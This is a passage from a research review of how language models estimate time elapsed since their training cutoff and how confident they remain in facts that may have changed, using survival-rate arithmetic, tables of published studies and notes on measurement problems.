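With a partial cutoff, some news from the months before the last drop is missing. Suppose a model learned of three quarters of the coaching changes between February 2023 and December 2024, and of none after that. A user asks in December 2025 whether a coach is still in his job, and the training data records no departure. Only the unreported quarter of the hazard applies to the first 22 months, but the full hazard applies to the last year. If coaches leave at a rate of 0.5 a year, the model should be about 48 percent confident that he is still there. Counting only the hazard since December 2024 would give 61 percent, and counting the full hazard since February 2023 would give 24 percent.

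Asking the model for its cutoff is a poor substitute for measuring it. Pęzik and colleagues compared the dates for each model.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Last measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
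| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | March 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the forecast would depend heavily on the choice of cutoff date. In September 2025, the remembered coach would have had a 56 percent chance of still being in post counting from OpenAI's date, 37 percent counting from the measured drop, and 14 percent counting from the model's own answer. Even when a model has today's exact date, its estimate of the time since its cutoff can therefore be wrong by years.

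### Verb tense and the stated year

A model also needs to know the current date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models directly what year it is. They also gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and compared the probabilities of the next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The current year implied by tense is the first year for which the present and future forms are more likely than the past forms.

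The year implied by the tense method differed from the training cutoff year by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months, across 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. It was too early for eight models, too late for one and correct for four. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed the same cutoffs by an average of 2.71 years, partly because it identifies the dominant version of a text. Adding a month to the sentence reduced the tense method's average error to nine months, and a single model accounted for over half of the remaining error.

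The implied year comes from the training text. The two open OLMo2 models trained first on a large collection of web pages and then on a smaller, curated set. Between the two stages, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples of the training text, and the counts moved in the same direction.

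The direct question gave much worse results in base models. The OLMo2 base models' average answers fell between 2011 and 2016, although their data ran to 2023. After training on example conversations, both versions answered 2023 however the question was worded. Most of this agreement came from learning to follow instructions, but the year depended partly on the examples. Removing every example containing a number of 1000 or more, and so all the years, changed the smaller model's answer to 2021. Shifting all the years by a fixed amount moved its answer by almost exactly that amount.

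The two years also seem to depend on different processes inside the network. In the larger OLMo2 model, the researchers found a single direction in the network's internal values that links a year to its tense. Replacing the value for one year with the value for another changed the tense of the next word. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year; the parts of the network that mattered for it changed with the wording of the question.

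The main experiment tested whether a date in the prompt would change both the year the model stated and the year its tense implied. The researchers first trained a version of the smaller OLMo2 model to use the current year given in a system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's first message. They then gave it each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the given year in 94.6 percent of cases, but the year implied by its tense matched in only 1.7 percent. Without the training, the figures were 50.7 and 1.4 percent.

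The 1.7 percent figure, which is six of the 351 years, understates the effect at realistic distances. The year implied by tense always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must be within those twelve years. The tense therefore matched the date in the prompt for about half of the years close to the model's cutoff, though some of those matches may be chance. A deployed model needs to handle a gap of one to three years, and failing to write as if it were 1900 would matter little to its forecasts.

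Results for other recent models varied widely. Each model received the same 351 years.

| Model | Stated year matches the prompt | Tense-implied year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Changing the model itself did not reliably move both the stated year and the year implied by verb tense either. Training on text with shifted years moved the stated year, but the tense matched only one of eight target years. Direct edits to the network's weights could bring the year implied by tense to within six years of each target, but barely changed the stated year.

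Van Adrichem and colleagues measured verb choices and stated years, so their results do not show whether a model's forecast confidence follows the verb choices, the stated years or neither. A model could write "In 2026 there will be" and still give a sensible probability that a minister will have left office by then. It could also write "was" and still treat every minister it learned about in training as current. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried to infer the year a model treats as the present by asking it for the most recent winner, host or holder of 18 prizes, events and offices, but the answers implied no consistent year.

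A direct test is to give a model the same question with several different dates in the prompt and record its probability each time. If a coach has a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, the model's confidence that the coach is still in the job should fall from 78 percent when the prompt's date is six months after the effective cutoff to 29 percent when it is two and a half years after. If the model states each date correctly but its confidence hardly changes, it is making little use of the date in its forecast.

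### Signs in ordinary answers

Some answers suggest that models often don't take the present into account. When asked about December with no year given, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 answered that Barack Obama was still serving as president, that mammoths were still alive, and that Adolf Hitler ruled Germany on 7 December. Most people would take "December" to mean the most recent one.

These trials were informal, and the answers don't necessarily show that the model had the wrong year. A Gemini model gave the same answer about mammoths, but its reasoning was that they had lived through many Decembers. GPT-4.1 may have associated 7 December with the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, since the probability it gave that Germany's rulers were Nazis fell from 100 percent to 20 percent when the question named 12 December instead. It seems to have picked a year from associations in the question,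 which is a different error from treating the training cutoff as today. Either error would produce the wrong elapsed time.

Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two cases from 2025 in which models disputed the date. In September, the programmer Simon Willison reported that Google's image model Nano Banana had placed December 2024 in the future, although its documented cutoff was June 2025. In November, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that a model had denied that the year was 2025 and suggested that he was trying to trick it. Willison's case is more surprising because the model placed the present at least six months before the end of its training data. Two anecdotes can't establish how often this happens, but a model that rejects a correct date in its prompt will misjudge how much time has passed since its cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that Llama 3's system prompt includes the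 current date. A cutoff published in a guide for programmers, like Anthropic's, helps the model only if a developer also puts it in the prompt.

Forecasts of dates provide a larger but less direct sample. Wu, Lu and colleagues asked six models to predict the month in which particular scientific advances would become public (*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, 2026). The advances all appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The predictions clustered on a few dates, most clearly for Llama 3.3. Its training data end in December 2023, and its predictions were densest around mid-2025.

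Llama 3.3 had the best date score of the six models, and its median prediction was only four months late. Wu and colleagues warn that such clusters can make predictions after the cutoff look more accurate than they are. Each model would have scored better by always predicting the average date of the events after its cutoff. Nobody could have known that average in advance, but the comparison shows how well a single repeated date can score when the true dates are close together.

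The study does not test what causes the clusters. Each model may treat its cutoff as the present and add a standard waiting time. If all the models added the same wait, those with later cutoffs should predict later dates. GPT-4o has the earliest cutoff of the six, October 2023, but its predictions were the latest, averaging February 2028. GPT-5.4 has the latest cutoff, August 2025, and its predictions averaged August 2026. The events differed somewhat between models, but not enough to explain a reversal of this size, so the waiting time would have to vary widely between models.

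The wording of the question probably contributed, because asking when a method "will be developed" implies that it does not exist yet. DeepSeek R1, with a cutoff of July 2024, did worse on advances published before its cutoff than on later ones, as one would expect if it gave future dates for both.

### When nobody gives the date

A model with no date in its prompt can still make a sensible forecast by averaging over the dates on which someone might be asking. Suppose that the question comes between six months and two and a half years after the effective cutoff, and that every time in between is equally likely. For a coach with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, confidence that he is still in post should be the average of the survival curve over those two years:

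$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{0.5}^{2.5} e^{-0.5t}\,dt = e^{-0.25}-e^{-1.25}\approx 0.49.$$

The next table compares three ways of handling the unknown date, with the expected Brier score over many such questions.

| What the forecaster assumes | Confidence in the remembered coach | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No time has passed | 100% | 0.51 |
| The date lies somewhere in the two-year range | 49% | 0.25 |
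| The exact date, which differs between questions | From 78% down to 29% | 0.23 |

A model that doesn't know the date can avoid more than half of the expected penalty by allowing for an unknown amount of time since its training cutoff, instead of assuming that none has passed. Learning the exact date then improves its score by only about 0.02.

A simpler rule would use the average elapsed time, 1.5 years, and give 47 percent. It works well here but badly for facts that change quickly. At a hazard rate of 2 a year, it gives 5 percent, while the correct average is 9 percent, because most of the chance that the fact still holds comes from the possibility that the question arrives early. For a state capital, with a rate of 0.001, both methods give about 99.9 percent.

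Lead time needs a separate factor because the question fixes it, while the time already passed is uncertain. If the user asks whether the coach will still be in post 13 weeks from now, the model should multiply the 49 percent by the 88 percent chance that he stays another 13 weeks, which gives 43 percent.

Known future events can also help. Suppose the training data give the date of an election one year after the cutoff, and the election has a 50 percent chance of replacing the finance minister, who will otherwise stay in office. There is a 75 percent chance that the election has already taken place, so the model should be 62.5 percent confident that she is still in office. It should not be 100 percent confident merely because its data contain no election result.

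For a price that follows a random walk, the average variance is the same as if the elapsed time were known to be 1.5 years. But the distribution has fatter tails, because it mixes narrow ranges from early dates with wide ones from late dates, so a normal range based on the average variance would be slightly too narrow for the most extreme outcomes.

The 49 percent is calibrated only over the whole two years. A model that always gives 49 percent is underconfident at the start of the period, when 78 percent of the remembered coaches still have their jobs, and overconfident at the end, when only 29 percent do. The error is the same for everyone who asks in a given month, so a test run in a single month could find serious miscalibration in a model that handles an unknown date correctly.

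Any clue to the date should narrow the range. If the user pastes in an email dated 18 months after the cutoff, that rules out the first year of the range, and confidence that the coach still has the job should fall from 49 to 37 percent, even if the email has nothing to do with football. The range should also reflect how long people use a model. Two and a half years would be too short for GPT-4o, given its planned shutdown date.

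## Confidence in facts that may have changed

A model that is told the date still has to work out how much to doubt each fact it remembers. Its confidence should fall as the date in the question moves later, and it should fall faster for the name of a football coach than for a state capital. Later work builds on an experiment that Dhingra, Cole and colleagues ran at Google, on models far smaller than today's, and reported in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021).

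### Moving the year in the question

The researchers started with T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, and trained it further on news from 2010 to 2018, drawn from a million articles per year. They blanked out names and dates for the model to fill in. They trained one version on sentences with the year in front, such as "year: 2014", and a second on the same sentences without the year. A baseline version was trained on Wikipedia instead of the news.

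The test used 50,310 fill-in questions whose answers change over time, such as which team Cristiano Ronaldo played for (Real Madrid in 2012, Juventus in 2019). On questions about 2019 and 2020, the years after the news data ended, the dated version scored 22.2 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, the undated version 19.8 and the baseline 15.3. No version predicted a change that happened after 2018. The dated version did better because it gave more of the answers that had not changed.

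To measure confidence, Dhingra and colleagues took the questions that each version of the model had answered correctly for 2018, asked them again for 2019 to 2029, and recorded how the log-probability of the 2018 answer changed. It fell in every version. In the dated version, it fell faster for facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had stayed the same.

Confidence fell, as it should, but the experiment had no target for the size of the fall. Assuming a constant hazard rate $\lambda$ would provide one, because the logarithm of the probability that a fact still holds would then fall by $\lambda$ each year. For a coach with a hazard rate of 0.5 per year, the logarithm should fall by 5.5 between 2018 and 2029, leaving a 0.4 percent chance that he is still in post. For a state capital with a rate of 0.001, it should fall by only 0.011.

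A separate test used 86 questions that the researchers wrote themselves. Every answer was one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries. They sorted the questions by how often they expected the answer to change:

- frequently, such as the host city of the NBA All-Star Game
- rarely, such as the city where an athlete plays
- never, such as the city where the Space Needle stands

The next measure was entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and rises as it spreads the probability more widely. The baseline's entropy was low and flat across years for all three groups. In both versions trained on news, entropy rose with the year and was highest for the frequent group and lowest for the group that never changes. The dated version's entropy was nearly flat for the rare and never groups until 2022, then rose even for landmarks, where it should have stayed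 flat.

Dhingra and colleagues call this analysis qualitative and say their set of 86 questions is probably biased because they chose it by hand. They also note that entropy depends on both the model's uncertainty and the number of possible answers. For example, there are more countries than cities with an American football team. About 4 percent of the news sentences contained a year, which they think explains how the undated version learned anything about dates.

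They also expected entropy to rise fastest for the facts that change most often, which is only partly right. The next table gives an ideal forecaster's entropy as the number of equally likely answers that would produce it.

| Question | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landmark's city | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An athlete's city, hazard rate 0.25, 30 possible cities | 3.6 | 12 | 29 |
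| A host city drawn afresh each year from 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Uncertainty about the host city should jump to its maximum in the first year without an announced host and stay there. A long, gradual rise is right for facts that change every few years. A model that correctly handles questions about frequently changing facts could therefore score poorly on a test that rewards a steep rise in uncertainty for them.

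### Later models

The closest later experiment appears to be one on past facts, in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025). Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 and earlier, half of them trained to follow instructions. They asked about 2,003 facts with known start and end dates, varying the date in the question. For instance, they compared the probability of "Barack Obama" as the answer to who was US president in 2011 and in 1998.

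On average, the models gave an answer the highest probability for dates within the period when it was true, and the probability fell gradually on either side. The five best models gave the answer a higher probability for a correct date than for an incorrect one in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons. But even the most reliable model got every comparison right for only 6 percent of the facts.

Dates do affect what newer models recall, but the result doesn't carry over directly to dates after the cutoff, because all the facts were already in the past when the models were trained. A model can lower its probability for Obama in 2019 because its training data covers his successor. For a date after the cutoff, the data can't include a successor, so only an expectation of change can lower the model's confidence. Ammar Khodja and colleagues also measured distance in multiples of each fact's duration,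 so their average curve can't show whether confidence falls faster per year for short-lived facts.

In *MuLan*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) tested whether six small language models (about 7 billion parameters each) are less confident about changeable facts than about fixed ones. They measured confidence as the probability of the first word or word fragment of the answer. Changeable facts have several answers in the training text, which would by itself lower confidence, so the researchers also included fixed facts with several answers, such as a country's neighbours.

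| Model | Fixed fact, one answer | Fixed fact, several answers | Changeable fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The chat version was more confident about everything, and the gap in its confidence between fixed facts with several answers and changeable facts shrank from 13 points to 4. Its answers on changeable facts scored only 32 out of 100 for overlap with the right answer, so a confidence of 0.79 looks much too high, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. A simple classifier using the chat model's internal values separated changeable facts from fixed facts with several answers 74 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a classifier given only the wording of the questions, so the model seems to have represented the difference even though its confidence barely reflected it.

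This study changed no dates, so it measures the starting level of confidence, not how fast confidence falls. The gap also shrank in only one of the three pairs of models. In the other two, it was slightly wider in the version trained to follow instructions (12 points against 9, and 11 against 7). Because this training can widen or narrow the gap, researchers should repeat Dhingra et al.'s test on chat models before assuming that the result holds for newer models.

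*TiEBe* (2025) reports that a group of models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick answered questions about notable events from 2015 to 2022 with fairly stable accuracy. For events from 2023 to 2025, accuracy dropped and most of the models declined to answer more often. Pęzik's team found the same pattern. These refusals are poor evidence that a model will be less confident in facts that may have changed. A model usually has no stored answer about an event after its cutoff, but it does have an old answer to a question such as who coaches a football team.

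### Surprise at events long after the cutoff

A few models have training data that ends decades or centuries ago, so they can be tested much further past their cutoffs. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training Talkie on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They gave the model nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and measured its surprise, which is high when the model gives the words a low probability. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

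The shape resembles the error curve of a series that returns to its average, where old information gradually stops helping. But the training data included some text from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie had learned something about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and that an earlier, smaller version had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. This would lower Talkie's surprise at events of the 1930s and 1940s, so the true rise may start earlier than the chart shows.

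*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several historical models on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The models' surprise also began to rise around their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. Such a rise does not have to come from the cutoff, though. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff, divides each model's surprise by that of a modern model. This ratio also rose after 1840 for models whose training data continued past that year. For one of them, it rose by 9 percent even though the training data included the history used in the test. The style and vocabulary of later accounts probably explain part of these rises.

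Levine and colleagues have also trained a modern version of Talkie, with the same design but using text from the web. Testing it on the same events would show how much of the rise comes from the descriptions themselves.

Even a clean surprise curve would not show whether the model had lowered its confidence. Suppose ten outcomes are equally likely and the model's information no longer helps. A forecaster who gives each outcome 10 percent averages 3.3 bits of surprise, while one who puts 90 percent on a single outcome and spreads the rest evenly averages 5.9 bits. Both averages stay flat as the distance from the cutoff grows, so a plateau could come from either forecaster.

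### Former holders and invented ones

*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing models' answers with a full record of who held each post and when. It defines a fact as drifted for a model if the correct answer has changed since the model's training cutoff. The paper tests six chat models, with cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, on 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. The correct answers come from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

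When a fact had changed, the models gave three kinds of wrong answer. The examples come from Llama-2, whose training cutoff was September 2022, and the counts cover all six models.

| Wrong answer | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| The holder at the cutoff, since replaced | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 | 396 |
| A holder who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 | 454 |
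| Someone with no record of holding the post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 | 2,139 |

Only 13 percent of these wrong answers named the person who held the post at the cutoff. Another 15 percent named an earlier holder, and 72 percent matched no holder in the record. The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and many of the posts were obscure. In the largest model, the share of unrecorded names was just over half, so it may well be lower in the much larger models that most people use.

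The models' confidence only loosely separated three kinds of answer. Average entropy, which is lower when a model is more confident, was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for answers naming holders who had left before the cutoff, and 2.93 for answers giving unrecorded names. But the models were more confident in 31 percent of the answers naming these former holders than in the typical correct answer. A filter that flagged high-entropy answers missed 55 percent of all answers naming these former holders.

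Elbadry and colleagues also tested whether confidence could be used to separate drifted facts from unchanged ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, entropy scored 0.53 and the best existing method they tried scored 0.57. The scores were low despite clear differences in average entropy. The unchanged facts probably included many that the models also didn't know, so a low-confidence answer could come from either group.

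A classifier trained on the models' internal values did much better, scoring between 0.83 and 0.95. It must have relied on things that make a change likely, such as the kind of post and the year in the question, because a model whose data end in 2022 contains no record of a coach's dismissal in 2023. For example, if half the questions concerned coaches with a hazard rate of 0.5 and half concerned owners with a rate of 0.03, all two years after the cutoff, a classifier that only distinguished coaches from owners would score 0.82.

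To rule out such explanations, Elbadry and colleagues gave the same questions to pairs of models whose cutoffs fell on either side of a change. The drift score was higher for the model with the earlier cutoff in at least 97.5 percent of comparisons. But some of the difference may come from the classifiers, because each model had its own, trained on labels that already depended on that model's cutoff.

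The survival formula needs little more than the kind of post and the distance from the cutoff, so it would help forecasting if the networks did represent both. However, the models seem to use the drift signal little in their answers. When the researchers removed it, none of 300 answers changed in Llama-2, and fewer than 10 percent changed in three other models.

### False memories and forecasts

A model may score worse if its training data named a coach who had already left than if it named no coach at all. Two years after its cutoff, a model with a correct hazard rate of 0.5 per year would assign that coach a 37 percent chance of still having the job, which adds 0.137 to its Brier score. A model with no information about the club might assign him 5 percent, which adds 0.0025.

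Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, looked for this effect in four recent models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7). They collected 1,300 Polymarket questions that resolved in 2023 and 2024, and asked each model for a probability and for the outcome if it remembered one. A second language model checked the details behind correct memories. For each question they studied, they then looked at how well the model remembered the ten most similar past questions.

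Forecasts were worse when a model remembered similar questions wrongly than when it did not remember them at all. For each of the ten similar questions that a model remembered wrongly, its squared loss was about 0.020 higher than if it had remembered the outcome but got some details wrong. For each one it did not remember at all, the loss was about 0.007 higher than that same baseline. The loss was no lower when the details were also correct.

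Bhaskara and colleagues call a wrong memory "confident" if the model's output included a claim to remember an outcome, regardless of the probability it gave. Its probabilities on those questions were less extreme than on the questions where it recalled the outcome correctly.

The paper describes the result as disagreement between model forecasts and market prices, but it is unclear whether the comparison used prices or actual outcomes. Its main analysis of recall used resolved questions from 2023 and 2024, which the models could partly remember. A separate analysis compared forecasts on still-open questions with Polymarket prices. Better memory of similar questions also went with smaller squared disagreement in that analysis, but the link was less than half as strong and disappeared under a logarithmic score. Market prices can also be wrong, so a forecast that disagrees with them is not necessarily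 in error.

Thin training data on a subject could cause both false memories and bad forecasts, so the finding doesn't show that correcting a model's memory would improve its forecast. It is still a reason to check what the model remembers before trusting the forecast.

### Three errors that look alike

A model that confidently names a former coach as the current one appears to make a frozen-world assumption, answering as if nothing had changed since the training cutoff. Three different errors can produce this answer. The model may have the wrong date and so underestimate how much time has passed. It may have the wrong starting state, because the coach it names had already left by the cutoff. Or it may have the right elapsed time but use too low a rate of change, as if coaches stayed for decades.

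The table shows how each error would affect a model's confidence that the coach it remembers is still in post, for a coach with a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. When no date is given, a forecaster without any of these errors assumes, as before, that the question is asked between six months and two and a half years after the cutoff. The model whose hazard rate is too low uses 0.05 a year.

| Error | Names the right coach at the cutoff? | No date given | Date two years after the cutoff | Date four years after the cutoff |
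|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| Wrong date | Yes | 100% | 37% | 14% |
| Wrong starting state | No | 49% | 37% | 14% |
| Too low a rate of change | Yes | 93% | 90% | 82% |

Stating the date in the prompt corrects the confidence of the model that had the wrong date. It hardly affects the model that assumes too low a rate of change, whose confidence stays above 80 percent even after four years. A model with the wrong starting state gives the right percentages for the wrong person, so its confidence alone can't reveal the error. A tester has to ask who held the post on the cutoff date and check the name.

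A model may also repeat a date correctly and then fail to use it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that verb tenses often failed to match the stated year, and confidence might fail in the same way. Confidence would then stay flat as the date changed, as it also would if the model assumed too low a rate of change. A question without a calendar date or a real person can distinguish these two causes: "A football club's coach was in his job on a certain day. What is the chance that he is still there two years later?" An answer near 37 percent would mean that the model has a reasonable rate but isn't applying it to the date. An answer near 90 percent would mean that the rate is too low.

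Smaller errors are harder to tell apart with a single question. Suppose two models both give 61 percent for a date two years after the cutoff, when the right answer is 37 percent. The first uses the right rate but counts one year too few, and the second counts the time correctly but uses half the right rate. At four years, the first gives 22 percent and the second gives 37 percent. If a tester plots the logarithm of the confidence against the date, a wrong rate changes the slope of the line, while a constant error in the date only shifts it up or down.

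Published studies already narrow down the possible causes in some cases. Every question Elbadry and colleagues asked included a year, so a missing date can't explain the old names. Of the 850 wrong answers that named a real holder, 454 named someone who had left before the cutoff, which suggests a wrong starting state. This could be due to an effective cutoff well before the stated one. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) finds that the age of remembered facts differs even between models of similar size and release date. For example, Llama 3.1 8B relies more on outdated answers than GPT-4o mini.

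The flat entropy of the baseline that Dhingra and colleagues tested is harder to interpret. The question included the year, so the model either didn't use it or predicted almost no change, and we can't tell which from their experiment.

Each error needs a different correction. Putting today's date in the prompt helps only if the model had the date wrong and can use the right one. A recent article can correct wrong information about the starting state. A model that underestimates change needs figures on how long facts of that kind usually last.

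## Accuracy and calibration by time since the cutoff

Four studies have also scored models on large sets of questions that resolved at different distances from the cutoff, and their results disagree. One finds that accuracy falls year after year, another finds no clear trend, a third finds a single jump at the cutoff, and the latest finds no drop. Measurement problems explain part of the disagreement, because question difficulty and model skill can change along with distance.

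### Why a steady decline is hard to measure

The total distance is the time from the model's cutoff date to the date a question resolves. Questions from different dates may differ in difficulty, and models with different cutoffs usually differ in skill. Suppose two models answer two large batches of questions and get these Brier scores, with the distance in brackets.

| | Batch 1, resolved in month 12 | Batch 2, resolved in month 18 |
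|---|---|---|
| Model A, cutoff in month 0 | 0.20 (12 months) | 0.23 (18 months) |
| Model B, cutoff in month 6 | 0.17 (6 months) | 0.20 (12 months) |

The models may be equally skilled and the batches equally hard, with each month of distance adding 0.005 to the score. Or distance may have no effect, with model B better by 0.03 and batch 2 harder by 0.03. Both explanations fit these four numbers exactly, as do many explanations in between.

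More data of the same kind do not help. Let $a_m$ be a skill term for each model, $b_q$ a difficulty term for each question, $t_q$ the resolution date, $c_m$ the cutoff date and $k$ the effect of each month of distance. The expected score is then

$$a_m + b_q + k(t_q-c_m) = (a_m-kc_m) + (b_q+kt_q).$$

The right-hand side contains only a term for the model and a term for the question, so for any value of $k$, some set of skill and difficulty terms fits the scores equally well. Demographers have the same trouble separating the effects of age, birth year and calendar year.

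A chart of one model's accuracy over time is the simplest example of this problem, because each successive month is further from the cutoff and also has a new set of questions.

A step in accuracy at the cutoff, by contrast, can be distinguished from the effects of question difficulty and model skill. Suppose the models also answer questions from month 3, which falls after model A's cutoff but before model B's. If model B remembers some of the outcomes, it will do unusually well on that batch, and model A will not. A difficulty term would move both models' scores on the batch, and a skill term would move model B's scores on every batch.

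A curved decline is an intermediate case. Suppose the questions ask whether remembered football coaches are still in their jobs, and accuracy follows the survival curve for a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, so that it is 78 percent at 6 months, 61 percent at 12 and 47 percent at 18. Between the two batches, model B goes from 6 to 12 months past its cutoff and loses about 17 points, while model A goes from 12 to 18 months and loses about 13. Differences in difficulty and skill could explain everything except the 4-point gap between those losses, so only a small part of a large decline is detectable.

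Even those 4 points depend on the assumption that skill and difficulty have additive effects on accuracy. If the effects are multiplicative, there is no difference left to explain, because both models keep 78 percent of their accuracy from one batch to the next.

### Human forecasts and models that differ only in cutoff

To measure a slope, a researcher needs outside information about either the questions or the models. Human forecasts can help check the questions. People have no training cutoff, so if their scores stay level from year to year, the questions probably did not become much harder. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made this check with Metaculus forecasts, using only those from the first two weeks after each question opened so that human scores would not improve merely because people waited until the answer was nearly known.

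The check covers only part of the difficulty. People who forecast a question in March have read the news up to March, so their scores reflect how hard the question was to forecast from that date. A closed-book model must also guess what happened between its cutoff and March. If those months were unusually eventful, the questions would be harder for the model but not for the people.

The other approach is to build models that differ only in their cutoff. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. All have the same design and 1.3 billion parameters, and each learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text. A newer model wrote the examples that taught them to follow instructions, also using each year's own documents. To keep out later knowledge, a program rejected any example containing content words that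 did not appear in its source document.

A researcher could ask all twelve models in this family the same questions about 2025. The models would have nearly equal skill, but their training cutoffs would range from about one year to about twelve years before the events in question. Yan and colleagues built the models to measure how much a financial backtest gains when the model has already seen the outcome. In their test without such leaks, they gave each year's headlines to the model from the year before, so the distance hardly varied. They found that the 2020 model's perplexity on company news headlines began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, and that models with other cutoff years showed the same pattern. The researchers did not measure how forecast calibration changed with distance.

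The effective cutoffs in this family could be earlier than the labels, because Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, and a page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s.

Later models also score slightly higher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, rising from 48.8 for the 2013 base model to 54.6 for the 2024 one, or about half a point a year. A similar rise in forecasting skill would be indistinguishable from a loss of accuracy with distance from the cutoff. All twelve models score close to 25 percent on MMLU, an academic test with four options per question, which is what guessing would give. Models this weak may have little forecasting ability to lose. A similar family called PIT, with 4 billion parameters per model, might do better.

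### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Calibration is easier to study than accuracy in one respect, because a researcher can measure how it changes with distance from the cutoff without separating the effect of distance from that of harder questions. Suppose a model's average confidence is 80 percent on questions close to its cutoff and 78 percent on distant ones, while its accuracy falls from 75 to 60 percent. Its overconfidence has grown from 5 percentage points to 18, so users who trust its confidence on distant questions will be misled by 18 points on average, whatever caused the fall in accuracy.

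The right correction still depends on the cause. If the distant questions were merely harder, next year's might be easier, and a rule that cut confidence by 18 points would then cut it too much.

The number of questions is the other obstacle. Take two groups of forecasts made with 80 percent confidence, one near the cutoff and one far from it. If 80 percent of the near group come true and 75 percent of the far group, a study needs roughly this many questions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm:

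$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}000.$$

Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 250 independent questions per group, and twenty questions about one election provide much less information than twenty independent ones. Detecting a curve takes even more questions. To find the 4-point discrepancy in the coaching example, each of the four combinations of model and batch would need nearly 5,000 independent questions.

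Most forecasting tests are small by this standard. Li, Wang and colleagues had 276 questions that resolved after the cutoffs of all their models. If these were split into a near half and a far half, a comparison of forecasts made at 80 percent confidence could reliably detect only a difference in accuracy of about 13 points or more.

### Four studies with different results

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) tested eight models on Daily Oracle, a collection of questions that language models write from each day's news, and reported a steady loss of accuracy. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used Metaculus questions and found no consistent change with distance from the cutoff. Li, Wang and colleagues also used Metaculus questions but found a sharp change at the cutoff. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) asked thirteen models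 to predict what American households earn, spend and expect, and found no large, systematic drop for data released after the cutoffs.

| Study | Questions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 31,510 written from news articles, January 2020 to December 2024 | Accuracy only |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2,256 from Metaculus, a quarter of them in the test set | Accuracy, and confidence compared with the crowd's instead of with outcomes |
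| Li, Wang and colleagues | 477 from Metaculus tournaments, 2023 to 2025 | Brier scores, without a separate calibration measure |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 tasks based on six household surveys | Prediction errors, without a calibration measure |

None of the four papers measures calibration by distance, which would require comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies at several distances. They do show how fast accuracy falls, and confidence should fall at the same rate. All four sort questions by when the answer came out, so they measure total distance from the cutoff and can't separate elapsed time from lead time.

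### Lost recall and lost foresight

A model can do worse after its cutoff because it cannot recall outcomes, or because its knowledge of the world is too old to forecast from. The first cause should produce a sudden drop at the model's own cutoff, and the second should produce a decline that continues beyond it.

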